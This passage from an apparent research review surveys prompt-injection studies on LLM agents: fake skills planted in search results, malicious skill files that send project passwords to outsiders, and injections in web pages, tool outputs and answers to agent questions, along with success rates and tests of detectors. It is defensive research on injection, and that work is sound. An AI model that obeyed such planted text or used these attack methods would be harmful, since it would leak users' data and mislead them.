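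The search results may also contain few genuine alternatives. In the main test, many of the genuine results described real products, but a narrow request about a new assistant may leave the model with nothing else to recommend. Chen and colleagues did not vary the amount of genuine evidence independently of brand familiarity, and they list this as future work.

A third possibility is that GPT-5.4-mini treats a question about installing software as a request for technical instructions, and the planted pages as documentation instead of advertising. A software topic alone isn't enough to cause the failure. Both of GPT-5.4-mini's errors in the main test concerned consumer technology, but the test included 66 attacked cases on that subject.

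Asking about obscure products with nothing to install, such as beehive scales, could separate these explanations. If GPT-5.4-mini accepted fake scales as readily as fake skills, unfamiliarity would be the main cause. In the shopping study by Bi and colleagues, a later OpenAI model recommended invented consumer brands fairly often, which gives some reason to expect this result.

Whichever explanation is right, GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% in the main test must have depended heavily on the questions. If the model had learned to recognise coordinated fakes in general, it would have done so when three pages agreed on a skill.

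### The browser test

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, compared a wider range of tasks, testing Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.4 first as browser agents and then as coding agents. The malicious text was on the website where the agent was working in the browser test, and in a skill file the agent had already loaded in the coding test. Because neither test involved search results, the findings apply to search agents only by analogy, but they show how much one model's behavior can vary between tasks.

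For the browser test, Saban built eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal. The agent receives a screenshot and a text outline of each page and must complete a multi-step task, such as requesting time off. Saban wrote the attacks by hand, basing many on descriptions in earlier papers. The attacks include pop-ups, false notices and altered form labels. Software checks whether the agent types a marked piece of data, visits a marked address or makes a change the user did not ask for.

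Saban reports that the attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 runs. Adding up the separate batches gives 82 runs for Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and 58 for GPT-5.4, four of which contained no attack. Saban excluded a banking task from the total because its stored answer no longer matched the balance on the page. That mismatch is a good reason to ignore the task's completion scores, but it doesn't affect whether a model obeyed a banner, and each model once stopped work on this task because a banner claimed it was already complete. With the task included, the attacks succeeded in 2 of 158 runs, or 1.3%, which is still very low.

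A few of the zeros are also weaker evidence of robustness than they look. In one batch, GPT-5.4 completed none of its ten email tasks because it ran out of steps. An agent that can't finish the user's task may also fail to finish the attacker's.

### Changing the system prompt

Saban varied the system prompt to test whether the resistance came from the model or from its instructions. One version gave no safety guidance, one was a standard prompt with warnings, one declared all page content untrusted, and one told the agent to follow any instructions or notices it saw on the page. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 each did 24 runs spread over the four versions. Both completed every task, and no attack succeeded. The closest any attack came to succeeding was when the older model copied the format of a fake notice but filled it with placeholder letters instead of real data.

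Saban concludes that the resistance is in the model's weights. The most interesting evidence is Claude's response to the prompt that invited obedience. A model that applied the instruction hierarchy literally would have obeyed that prompt and done what the notices said, but Claude evidently judged that the prompt's writer did not mean notices like these.

The evidence is thin, however, with only about six runs per prompt for each model. Before Saban fixed a software bug, an earlier round on Claude-Sonnet-4.6 produced one success under the prompt without safety guidance, but the repeat did not reproduce it. GPT-5.4 was not tested, so the conclusion applies only to the two Claude models.

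### An automated attacker and attacks in images

Handwritten attacks may fail only because they resemble the examples that developers train on. Saban therefore also ran a simple automated attacker, which adds random strings to a handwritten attack and keeps any string that improves the result. For each model, it had up to five tries at each of ten combinations of task and attack. None of the 50 runs on Claude-Sonnet-4.6 or the 50 on GPT-5.4 succeeded.

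The automated attack adds little to the handwritten result. The program scores 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, so it can't learn from a run of failures, and its 100 attempts were little more than random guesses. The experiment cost about $10. Saban makes no larger claim for it and expects stronger automated attackers to do better.

A further test did find weaknesses when the models used a browser. Saban ran both models on pages from an existing benchmark, VPI-Bench, which places attacks in pop-ups, emails and chat messages. Each model began to pursue the attacker's goal in 3 of 25 runs. One of these six failures came in the 30 runs with pop-ups, and the other five came in the 20 runs with emails or chat messages. In most cases the agent opened an outside site but was stopped by a login requirement, which an attacker who controlled the site could have removed. These models are therefore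 safe in only some browser settings.

### The coding test

For the coding test, Saban used SkillBench, a set of malicious skill files written by hand. The agent loads one at the start of a session. A developer then gives the agent an ordinary instruction, such as saving and uploading recent changes to a project. The skill's procedure includes a harmful step, such as sending the project's passwords to an outsider. A script imitates the computer's responses, and a judge model reads the transcript to decide whether the agent completed the harmful step. Saban rechecked a sample of the verdicts by hand and agreed with at least 90% of them.

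| Model | Most successful attack method | All reported methods combined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (66.8%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 of 100 (96%) | 264 of 300 (88.0%) |

Against Claude-Sonnet-4.6, one of Saban's three methods succeeded every time and the other two failed in all 80 runs, so the combined figure doesn't match the result for any single method. The average would have been very different if Saban had reported a different number of methods, even with the same model. The method that worked best on GPT-5.4 is one of the two that Claude resisted completely, so neither model is more robust than the other against every method.

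The results cover three methods for Claude and six for GPT-5.4, out of 54 that Saban released. They show that some handwritten skill files defeat these models nearly every time, but not how often a typical malicious skill would succeed.

### Choosing a skill and obeying one

Claude-Sonnet-4.6 recommended none of the fake skills in SearchGEO, but it failed one of Saban's tests, where it followed the instructions in a skill file 40 times out of 40. Recommending a skill and following its instructions are different stages of the same process.

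In SearchGEO, Claude has to decide whether to recommend an unfamiliar skill. All the support for the skill comes from search results, which Claude's developer has told it to treat with scepticism. If Claude has doubts, it can refuse to recommend the skill, which counts as a pass.

In Saban's test, somebody has already decided to use the skill. The model receives the file as the procedure for the job, and the developer expects the agent to follow it. A coding agent that questioned every line of its skill files would be of little use. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that defences against injection rely on a boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A skill is itself a set of instructions, so a malicious command in it has the same authority as the legitimate ones.

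The instruction hierarchy gives limited help here for the same reason. Loading a skill is a natural way for a user to delegate authority to a file. If the user asks the agent to upload some changes and the skill adds a "check" to run first, the two instructions don't conflict. The model has to work out whether the user would want the extra step, which often depends on the circumstances. For example, copying a project to a second server could be a routine backup or theft, depending on the company. The benchmark *Skill-Inject* (2026) reflects this by separating 30 injected instructions that no agent should ever carry out from 41 that could be legitimate in the right context.

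The two results for Claude are compatible because it can be strict about recommending a stranger's skill and still obey a skill that someone has installed. This strictness protects only users who rely on the agent to choose skills, and many will install them from a marketplace or a colleague. GPT-5.4-mini failed at both points, recommending 17 of the 18 fake skills and obeying the malicious files in 88.0% of runs, despite its near-perfect score on ordinary recommendations.

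### How much of the difference comes from the task

Saban argues that only the setting changed between the browser test and the coding test. The models, the type of threat and the date were the same, and the test programs were similar in style. On this view, the models resist browser attacks because developers have trained them heavily to do so, and that training has not extended to skill files.

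This explanation is plausible for Claude-Sonnet-4.6. Saban cites Anthropic's browser test, which counts an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. The success rate fell from 49.36% on Claude-Sonnet-4.5 to 1.29% on Claude-Sonnet-4.6. But there are no comparable figures for skill files, so we can't tell whether resistance there stayed the same or improved by less.

The attacks also differed. Many of the browser attacks imitate descriptions in other people's papers. The skill files belong to a numbered series of 54, and every method in the results is number 32 or later. The release also includes settings for testing how a skill's length and format affect success. If Saban improved the files while developing the series, the coding agents faced better attacks than the browser agents.

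Other studies suggest that the wording of an attack can produce differences this large without any change of setting. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao et al., 2026) found that plainly malicious skill files succeeded in 0% of tasks on every model. Files that software had repeatedly revised succeeded in 47.0% of tasks on Claude-Sonnet-4.6 in Claude Code, 43.0% on the same model in OpenClaw, 28.7% on GPT-5.4 and 29.2% on Claude-Opus-4.6.

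The same thing happens in browsers. For *BrowseSafe++*, a separate project from SearchGEO, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and tested them on browser agents. The original injections worked on only a few percent of tasks, but after a program revised them in response to each agent's behaviour, they worked on 78.79% on average. Much of Saban's contrast could therefore come from using weak attacks in the browser and strong ones in the skill file, even if the models were equally resistant in both settings.

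The level of trust changed too, as the comparison of the two skill tests showed. Saban replies that in both settings a well-meaning user meets a third party's malicious text. That is true, but someone who loads a skill has asked the agent to follow its instructions, while the user of a website has not. However, when the prompt explicitly extended trust to the page by telling Claude to obey its notices, Claude still didn't comply. Trust alone may therefore not be enough for an attack to succeed, though half a dozen runs with crude attacks are weak evidence.

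Results from ordinary project files are consistent with trust having an effect. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on poisoned software projects without loading any skills. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.6, and the attacks succeeded in roughly 5% to 26% of runs, depending on the agent and on how the user phrased the request. These rates are far below Saban's highest rates for the same kind of work, but the attack text also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of trust.

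Attack success also varies with the agent program that runs the model. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 30 cases of skill poisoning in each of several programs, and the success rate ranged from 0.0% to 53.3% across them. That range is nearly as wide as the gap Saban found between browsing and coding for the same model. Saban's browser agent worked on functioning web pages, while the coding agent received scripted responses, and nobody has measured how much this difference contributed to the gap.

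Low attack success rates in other tests need the same care, because in some skill tests the agent may never open the poisoned file, so the attack fails without the model resisting it. *SkillHarm* (2026) reports a second success rate that covers only runs in which the agent used the file. Saban's agents load the skill at the start, which removes this problem but also makes the rates higher than in tests where the agent chooses whether to load it.

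*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long command-line tasks, with instructions hidden in files, program output and other material. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 had the lowest rate because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped before the attack had a full chance to work, which explains the apparent conflict with Saban's 100%.

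The SearchGEO comparison is cleaner than Saban's because the model and the form of attack stayed the same, and in both tasks the planted text arrived in search results. The tasks still differed in things such as subject, stakes and the amount of genuine evidence, but a real user would also change these by asking a new kind of question. The main weakness is the small sample. GPT-5.4-mini faced 38 attacked skill questions, all from one research group and many of them variations on a few scenarios.

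### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated SearchGEO's skill test on the same models or on later ones. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.5, did almost as badly as GPT-5.4-mini. The closest evidence on later Claude models comes from *BrowseSafe++*, which deals with injected instructions rather than false evidence.

The researchers sorted the attackers' goals into those that only change the agent's answer and those that make it change something else, such as a setting or a file. After revision, attacks on answers succeeded against Claude-Sonnet-5 in 40.57% of cases, and attacks that required a change succeeded in 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. Both models may be more cautious about taking actions than about giving answers. Goals that involve an action may also be harder to reach because more steps have to go right.

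If the models really are more careful about taking actions, they may not be as careful about recommending them. When GPT-5.5 told a SearchGEO user how to install a fake skill, it only had to write a line of text, which the user or another agent would then run.

*BrowseSafe++* also makes an unusually well-controlled comparison of two tasks, using the same pages for both with 15 models. In one task, the model had to say whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it had to do a job for a user while reading that page. Some models followed an injection while doing the job, even though they correctly flagged the same injection when asked to look for one.

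## The same attack delivered through a different channel or agent program

Saban's browser and coding tests changed several things at once, so they can't show how much each change mattered. A cleaner design keeps the malicious text the same and changes only how it reaches the model. Some researchers change the channel, for example by presenting the text as a retrieved document instead of a chat message, and others change the agent program around the model.

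### The same text in four wrappers

In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) used school maths problems to test the effect of the channel. The model solves a problem, then receives a malicious text and has to answer again. The text contains a faulty solution, a false answer described as verified, or an order to disregard the earlier reasoning. The attack stays the same whether it arrives as a follow-up chat message, a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another AI agent.

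Each problem has one correct answer, so a program can score the results without a judge model. For a given channel $c$, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_c = \frac{\text{problems solved before the attack but not after it}}{\text{problems solved before the attack}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) here covers only problems the model first answered correctly. Small models fail many of these problems unaided, and an ordinary ASR could count those errors as successful attacks. One of the trained models, for instance, solved 164 problems, then switched to a wrong answer on 10 of them after reading a malicious document, so its ASR is 10/164, or 6.1%. The measure may still slightly overstate the attacker's success, because it counts any wrong second answer, including errors the model might have made without the attack.

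The main comparison used six snapshots of a small model, saved while the researchers were training it to resist malicious follow-up messages. The same attacks succeeded in 173 of 960 cases (18.0%) when they came as follow-up messages and in 509 of 960 (53.0%) when they came as retrieved documents. Each set of 960 cases pools six snapshots of one model, so the cases aren't fully independent, but a gap this large can't plausibly be chance.

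Much of the gap existed before the training, however. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had an ASR of 41.4% on follow-ups and 65.5% on documents, a difference of 24 points. Training against follow-ups then cut the ASR by about 23 points on follow-ups and about 12 points on documents, so the resistance carried over only partly to documents.

Mishra and colleagues also tested four other open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without training them. The gap between the most and least effective wrappers was 22 to 27 points, depending on the model. Follow-ups were the least effective on all four models, and either documents or tool outputs were the most effective.

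### Training on one channel and testing on the others

To see what a model learns from each channel, Mishra and colleagues trained separate copies of the 3-billion-parameter model. They attacked each copy only through its assigned channels and rewarded it for answering correctly after the attack and for keeping the sound parts of its earlier reasoning. About 15% of the cases are harmless, so a copy can't succeed by ignoring or refusing everything. The table gives each copy's ASR, in percent, at the end of training.

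| Channels used in training | Follow-up | Document | Tool output | Agent message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| Documents | 14.5 | 6.1 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 18.2 |
| Tool outputs | 20.0 | 20.2 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| Agent messages | 19.6 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Documents and tool outputs | 11.3 | 5.2 | 21.7 | 17.5 | 13.9 |

The copy trained on documents looks nearly safe when tested only on documents, but its transfer gap is $25.7 - 6.1 = 19.6$ points for tool outputs and $26.5 - 6.1 = 20.4$ points for agent messages. A developer who trained and tested only on documents would underestimate the risk from the other two channels by a factor of four.

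Training can improve robustness on other channels even when the transfer gap is large. The same copy's ASR on tool outputs fell from 59.4% to 25.7%, a bigger improvement than many defences achieve on the channel they were built for. The gap is wide mainly because ASR fell even more on documents.

Training on tool outputs gave a more even result, between 15.0% and 20.2% on all four channels. Mishra and colleagues describe a trade-off between depth and breadth, in which document training gives the strongest protection on a single channel and tool training gives broader protection. They suggest this is partly because tool outputs mix status fields, source information and content, so the model can't rely on a single cue to recognise untrusted text. The copy trained on agent messages did better on documents than on agent messages, so it doesn't fit the pattern of a specialist, and its transfer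 gap to documents is negative.

Joint training on documents and tool outputs gave the best average. Compared with training on documents alone, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on agent messages from 26.5% to 17.5%, even though the training included no agent messages. But the jointly trained copy had an ASR of 21.7% on tool outputs, higher than the 15.0% of the copy trained on tool outputs alone. The joint copy alternated between the two channels, so it may have been trained less on each.

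Small differences in the table deserve little weight because each figure rests on fewer than 200 problems and results shifted during training. A larger 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 10.4% on documents after one pass through the training data, 18.0% after two and 13.6% at the end. Its average ASR over the four channels was lowest after the first pass, at 9.4%, so the final version was slightly less robust.

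Rewording the attack raised its success rate less than changing the channel did. When the researchers rewrote the malicious documents in phrasings the model had not met in training, the attack success rate (ASR) against the document-trained copy rose from 6.1% to 10.0%, compared with about 26% for attacks delivered through tool outputs and agent messages. Attacks written to exploit what the model had learned reached 23.8%.

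### Is it a matter of authority?

A possible explanation for these figures is that a document or tool output looks more official than a casual chat message, so the model gives it more weight. Mishra and colleagues use "authority" as shorthand for this but do not claim to have isolated it. A new wrapper also changes the formatting, the attack's position in the text and the notes about where the text came from. Any of these could affect the result, as could the model's earlier training on similar-looking material.

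In a further test, the ASR was 5.5% with both the document wrapper and a system prompt about retrieved content, 10.0% with the wrapper alone, 11.3% with the prompt alone and 60.5% with neither. Either signal alone gave most of the protection, which suggests that the model had learned to be careful when something identified the text as a document, but had not learned to recognise the attack itself. However, the 60.5% is hard to reconcile with the 14.5% on follow-up messages, which have no document wrapper either.

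The authority explanation also conflicts with the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a user's message above a document. A model that had learned this ranking should obey a malicious follow-up more readily than a malicious document, but these models did the opposite. A document may be better evidence than a chat message, even though it has less right to give orders. That could explain the gap for maths attacks, which are mostly false claims. It would not explain why the gap also appeared with explicit orders, which succeeded against the untrained model about 70% of the time as follow-ups and 92% to 96% of the time in the other wrappers.

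A better test of authority would change only the name of the source and keep the text's layout and length constant. *DRNOISE* came close to this. In its tests, a magazine review misled GPT-5.4 more than a forum post did, but an official audit misled it no more than the review did, so apparent authority may matter only up to a point.

TRACER's exact figures apply only to small, open models doing arithmetic under template-based attacks. A wrong answer to a maths problem differs greatly from a bad product recommendation or an unauthorised email. However, the channel effect also appears in larger models doing more practical work.

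### Attacks in an answer the agent asked for

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them much larger, as agents that handle office work, messages, travel and banking. It used 728 pairs of a task and an attacker's goal, each in two versions. In the ordinary version, the user gives complete instructions and the attack arrives in a tool's output, such as an email the agent opens. In the other version, the request lacks one necessary detail, such as the recipient of a payment. The agent has to ask for it, and the attack arrives with the answer.

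The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini-3-Flash, and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5. Claude-Opus-4.7's ASR stayed near zero in both versions. Some models asked for clarification more often than others, but the pattern held when the researchers counted only the cases where all ten models had asked.

In the new version, the agent had just asked a question, and the attack also came through a new channel. To separate the effects of these two changes, Sehwag and colleagues ran a test in which the agent asked its question, received a harmless answer, and then encountered the attack in an ordinary tool output. This raised the attack success rate by only 2.3 to 5.0 points for the Gemini models and lowered it for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Asking a question by itself therefore accounts for at most 5 points of the 33.5-point increase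 for Gemini-3-Flash. Most of the rest comes from the channel, or from the combination of the two changes.

For these models, the order of the channels by attack success is nearly the reverse of that for the models in TRACER. Attacks in tool outputs almost never worked on the strongest models, while the same instructions in a user's message often succeeded more than 60% of the time. The instruction hierarchy should produce this pattern. An answer to the agent's own question falls between these two channels. It arrives as tool output, but the agent expects it to contain the user's wishes.

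The figures might make the attack look easier to carry out than it is. When a user types the answer directly, a stranger cannot add anything to it, so the attacker needs some access to the channel that carries the answer or has to get the user to paste in text from elsewhere. A search agent that asks what the user needs before searching would have the same weak point, but Sehwag and colleagues did not test search agents.

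The difference was even sharper in *GitInject* (2026), which tested a coding assistant running on Claude-Sonnet-4.5 that reviews proposed changes to software projects. The researchers had another model write ten variations of each of two attacks. All 20 succeeded when placed in the project's configuration file, which is meant to give the assistant instructions, and all 20 failed in the description of a proposed change. Each variation ran only once, in one workflow, but so complete a split leaves little doubt that the location mattered. The result also fits Saban's findings on skill files.

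### The effect of searching more

For a search agent, the channel usually stays the same, but the scaffold can change. Dong and colleagues ran the SafeSearch cases in three scaffolds. The simplest searches once, using the user's exact words. The second lets the model write its own queries and search up to three times. The third, a "deep research" program, breaks the question into parts, searches for each, checks whether it has found enough and then writes the answer.

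GPT-4.1-mini's attack success rate fell from 90.5% in the first scaffold to 77.8% in the second and 57.4% in the third. Stronger models also benefited from choosing their own searches. GPT-5's rate fell from 18.4% in the first scaffold to 5.0% in the second, and Claude-Sonnet-4.5's fell from 19.8% to 4.6%. The very low scores for these two models therefore depend on the scaffold, and in the simpler first one, both misled users in nearly one case out of five.

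Deep research looks like the safest design, but it also searches more, so Dong and colleagues gave the second and third scaffolds the same search budgets. They tested one version in which the agent could stop early and another in which it had to use the whole budget. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's ASR in percent.

| Scaffold | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses searches, may stop early | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
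| Model chooses searches, must use all | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

The deep research program had looked safer than the simpler scaffold largely because it made the model keep searching. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide when to stop, it stopped after a few searches, so a larger search budget did not help. When both programs had to use the full budget, the simpler scaffold was safer at every budget.

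It is unclear why the program does worse with the same amount of searching. One possible reason is that its parts pass information to one another. A helper agent first answers each part of the question the way the simplest and most vulnerable scaffold does. The model that writes the final answer may then receive the planted claim as the helper's finding instead of as a web page, in which case the scaffold has also changed the channel through which the attack arrives.

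The benefit of searching more depends partly on the design of the test. In SafeSearch, every search after the first adds only genuine results, which dilute the false one. An attacker with several pages could place them in later searches too. Attacks succeeded more often when the page was planted in the third search, which suggests that extra searches protect the agent mainly when they come after the attack. Showing the model more results per search also made attacks succeed less often, probably because it too diluted the false result.

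These figures seem to vary between runs. GPT-4.1-mini scored 77.8% in the main test, 74.6% in the budget test and 66.6% in a check on who writes the pages, apparently with the same scaffold and budget each time. The genuine search results may have changed between tests. The drop from 74.6% to 49.9% with forced searching is too large for such variation to explain, but a difference of five or ten points between two scaffolds could easily disappear if the tests were repeated.

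### One program, opposite effects

Chen and colleagues repeated the SearchGEO attacks on three models in two new conditions. In the first, they added a defence prompt based on guidance from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security advice. The prompt tells the agent to rank sources by reliability, look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat everything it retrieves as possibly hostile. In the second, they ran the models in OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the skill test, with its default settings and no defence prompt. The table gives the ASR in percent.

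| Model and attack | Original scaffold | Defence prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, all attacks | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, forged authority | 27.3 | 25.0 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all attacks | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, forged authority | 22.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, all attacks | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, forged authority | 25.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |

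OpenClaw made DeepSeek and MiniMax safer overall and Gemini slightly less safe, but Gemini's results changed much more on some individual attacks. Its attack success rate for forged authority rose by 31.8 points, from 12 to 26 of the 44 questions. The rate for the citation chain, which also begins with a forged authority, rose from 65.9% to 79.5%. The rate fell from 18.2% to 2.3% for made-up facts in the invisible parts of a page, and from 72.7% to 63.6% for false consensus. OpenClaw seems to make Gemini more likely to accept claims from a source that looks official, without making it more susceptible to false claims in general.

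Chen and colleagues did not identify which part of OpenClaw is responsible. Its default set-up includes instructions, tools, skills and plug-ins, any of which could affect how the model reads a page. They also had to change the program to make a fair comparison. They started a fresh session for each question so that earlier answers would not influence later ones, and they told every model to search. They also added a note to stop DeepSeek from applying OpenClaw's instructions about when to stay silent, which it had done on 60% of simple questions.

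Without the instruction to search, Gemini searched the web on only 29% of questions and MiniMax on 0.3%. An unmodified OpenClaw might have had a very low ASR because the agent rarely saw the planted pages. The instruction makes the comparison more informative about the models' judgement, but less representative of what an ordinary OpenClaw user would experience.

The defence prompt lowered the overall ASR for all three models, by between 7 and 11 points. It worked best on MiniMax, where the ASR for forged authority fell from 25.0% to 4.5%. On Gemini it did little against forged authority and nothing against the citation chain, where the ASR rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. The prompt advises agents to find two or three supporting sources, and in a citation chain the attacker supplies three. Even so, the prompt reduced false consensus on every model, so the models weren't merely counting sources.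 Chen and colleagues measured false rejections only in their skill test, so some of the improvement could come from agents that had become reluctant to recommend any unfamiliar product, including real ones.

A shorter warning did less in SafeSearch, where a reminder that some websites may be unreliable was largely ineffective. Dong and colleagues got better results by changing the scaffold so that GPT-4.1-mini inspected each search result and removed suspicious ones before the agent saw them. This roughly halved the attack success rate on the two agents they tested. The filter caught only 44.2% of the planted pages, but GPT-4.1-mini accepted nearly all such pages when it was answering the question itself. Like some of the models in *BrowseSafe++*, it could often recognise a bad page when that was its only task.

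### Attacks built for a different program

A comparison of scaffolds can also favour one of them by accident. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, a separate project from SearchGEO, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,998 stored attacks on agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the attacks succeeded in 46.7% of cases in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and in 35.6% in OpenClaw. The rates were 63.1% and 26.1% respectively in office workflows, but 66.2% and 65.0% in legal tasks.

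But the researchers had refined these attacks until they worked on a trial agent, such as GPT-5.1 in the same OpenAI toolkit. The stored attacks are therefore better suited to that toolkit than to OpenClaw, and an attacker who refined them on OpenClaw might narrow or reverse the gap. Comparing programs with the same attack is fair only if nobody developed the attack on one of them.

A more complex agent program doesn't reliably help either. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on Android phone tasks with malicious content inside the apps. The researchers replaced a simple agent program with one that plans ahead, reviews its own actions and keeps notes. Attacks still succeeded in 52.3% of the cases the researchers could score, no less often than before. They caution that the result may not hold for programs that require the user's approval before important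 actions. Such a program could block a harmful action even if the attack still misled the model, but it wouldn't stop a search agent from giving bad advice, because advice involves no action to approve.

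## Attack detectors tested on data sets they never saw

The filter that Dong and colleagues put in front of their search agents is a simple detector, a program that labels text as malicious or harmless so that other software can block the malicious text. Some detectors, usually small language models trained on labelled examples, screen text before the main model reads it. Others, called probes, classify text while the main model reads it, using the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally at each layer.

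A detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm on harmless text. Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

Outside researchers can train a detector themselves and choose which data to leave out of its training, which they can't do with ChatGPT or Claude. Detector studies can therefore control how unfamiliar the test data is much more tightly than the tests of search agents described so far.

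### Why a random split flatters a detector

Researchers usually test a detector by training it on a random portion of a data set and measuring its accuracy on the rest. The test examples are new to the detector, but they come from the same sources as the training examples and are often built from the same templates.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained and tested a detector built from the small language model DeBERTa-v3 on a random split of 5,441 synthetic prompts. Most of the prompts pair a task, such as summarising, with a short document. The detector scored 100%, but 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, and the training data included every type of attack in the test.

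Akhi then kept three types of attack out of training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. On a test where these types made up 488 of the 811 attacks, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that labeling every input malicious would have scored.

The new attacks were unfamiliar to the detector but not especially hard for it to learn. After Akhi added just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data, the detector's performance on a related set of test cases rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

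A detector published by the security company ProtectAI scored 93.6% on the same test without training on Akhi's data. It caught all 300 encoded attacks, while Akhi's detector caught 18.2% of them. But Akhi's detector caught every injection inside a document, while ProtectAI's caught 78.9%. Each detector probably did best on the attacks its training data covered, so the same test can be familiar to one detector and unfamiliar to another.

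### Leaving out one data set at a time

A stricter test leaves all data from one source out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public data sets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The samples include ordinary questions and emails, harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), and injections hidden in emails and tool outputs. Two of the sets used the same password-guarding prompt, so Fomin merged them into one for this test, leaving 17.

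Fomin runs each sample through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and records the activations of the model's last layer at the end of the user's message. Fomin then trains a simple classifier on the activations from 16 data sets and tests it on the 17th, repeating this until each data set has been left out of training once. The standard comparison, five-fold cross-validation, mixes all the samples together, divides them at random into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four.

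Fomin compares the two methods using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless texts flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The detector's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on data sets left out of its training. Given 1,000 random pairs of an attack and a harmless text, it would rank about 4 pairs in the wrong order in the first test and about 88 in the second. The AUC also fell from 0.999 to 0.920 with Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 with two small Qwen models. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models, although the rounded figures for the smallest model give a gap of nearly 17.

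Some of the fall may come from combining the results. Eleven of the 17 data sets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so AUC can't be calculated for them individually. The overall figure therefore pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, pooling can rank some harmless text above attacks, even when each classifier ranks its own data well.

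This is also a practical problem because a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the new data. The best threshold in Fomin's test ranged from 0.01 on some data sets to 0.73 on another. The table shows percentage accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the six data sets with an official test portion.

| Data set | Content | Rest of the set in training | Whole set left out |
|---|---|---|---|
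| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulative and harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 |

When trained without Enron emails, the detector flagged 17.4% of them as attacks, but its performance on SafeGuard barely dropped. The two columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little.

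Of these attacks, injections hidden in tool outputs are the most similar to malicious search results. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in one data set of such injections, InjecAgent, even though it wasn't trained on that data set. The same method caught none of them on the smallest Qwen model, a failure that a developer would have missed by looking only at the average over data sets.

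Testing a detector on a data set left out of training can still be too easy if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out both collections of harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### Shortcuts that identify the data set

A detector can do well on a random split by recognising where a text came from. Every Enron email in the collection is harmless, so any feature typical of Enron emails predicts the correct label.

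To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A classifier trained on all the data gives feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Training it again without data set $i$ gives the weight $w_j^{(-i)}$. The feature's retention is the smallest share of its weight that remains when any one data set is missing:

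$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

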